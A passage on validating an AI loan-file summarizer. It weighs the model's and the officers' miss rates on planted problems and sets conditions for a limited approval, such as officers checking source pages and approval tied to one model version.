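The validator also has to consider the claims about omissions and officers together. The model missed 6% of planted problems, and officers missed 30% of planted errors. If these misses were independent, about 1.8% of serious problems would get past both. They probably are not, because a problem in a footnote is hard for both the model and the officer to spot, and an officer who trusts the summary may never open that page. In the worst case, officers would catch none of the problems the model missed, and the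 figure would be 6%. The validator can test this by giving officers the 12 drafts that left out a planted problem, mixed in with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the problems they notice. Twelve cases give only a rough estimate, so the validator would want to plant more problems.

On this evidence, a validator could reasonably approve the system for typed accounts and modest loans, with conditions. Files with handwritten accounts go straight to an officer. For files the system summarizes, the officer must open the source page for every figure that affects the decision, and may not refuse a loan based on the summary alone. The approval covers only one version of the model and one prompt. If the vendor withdraws that version before the bank has tested its replacement, the officers go back to reading the files themselves, at 30 a week.
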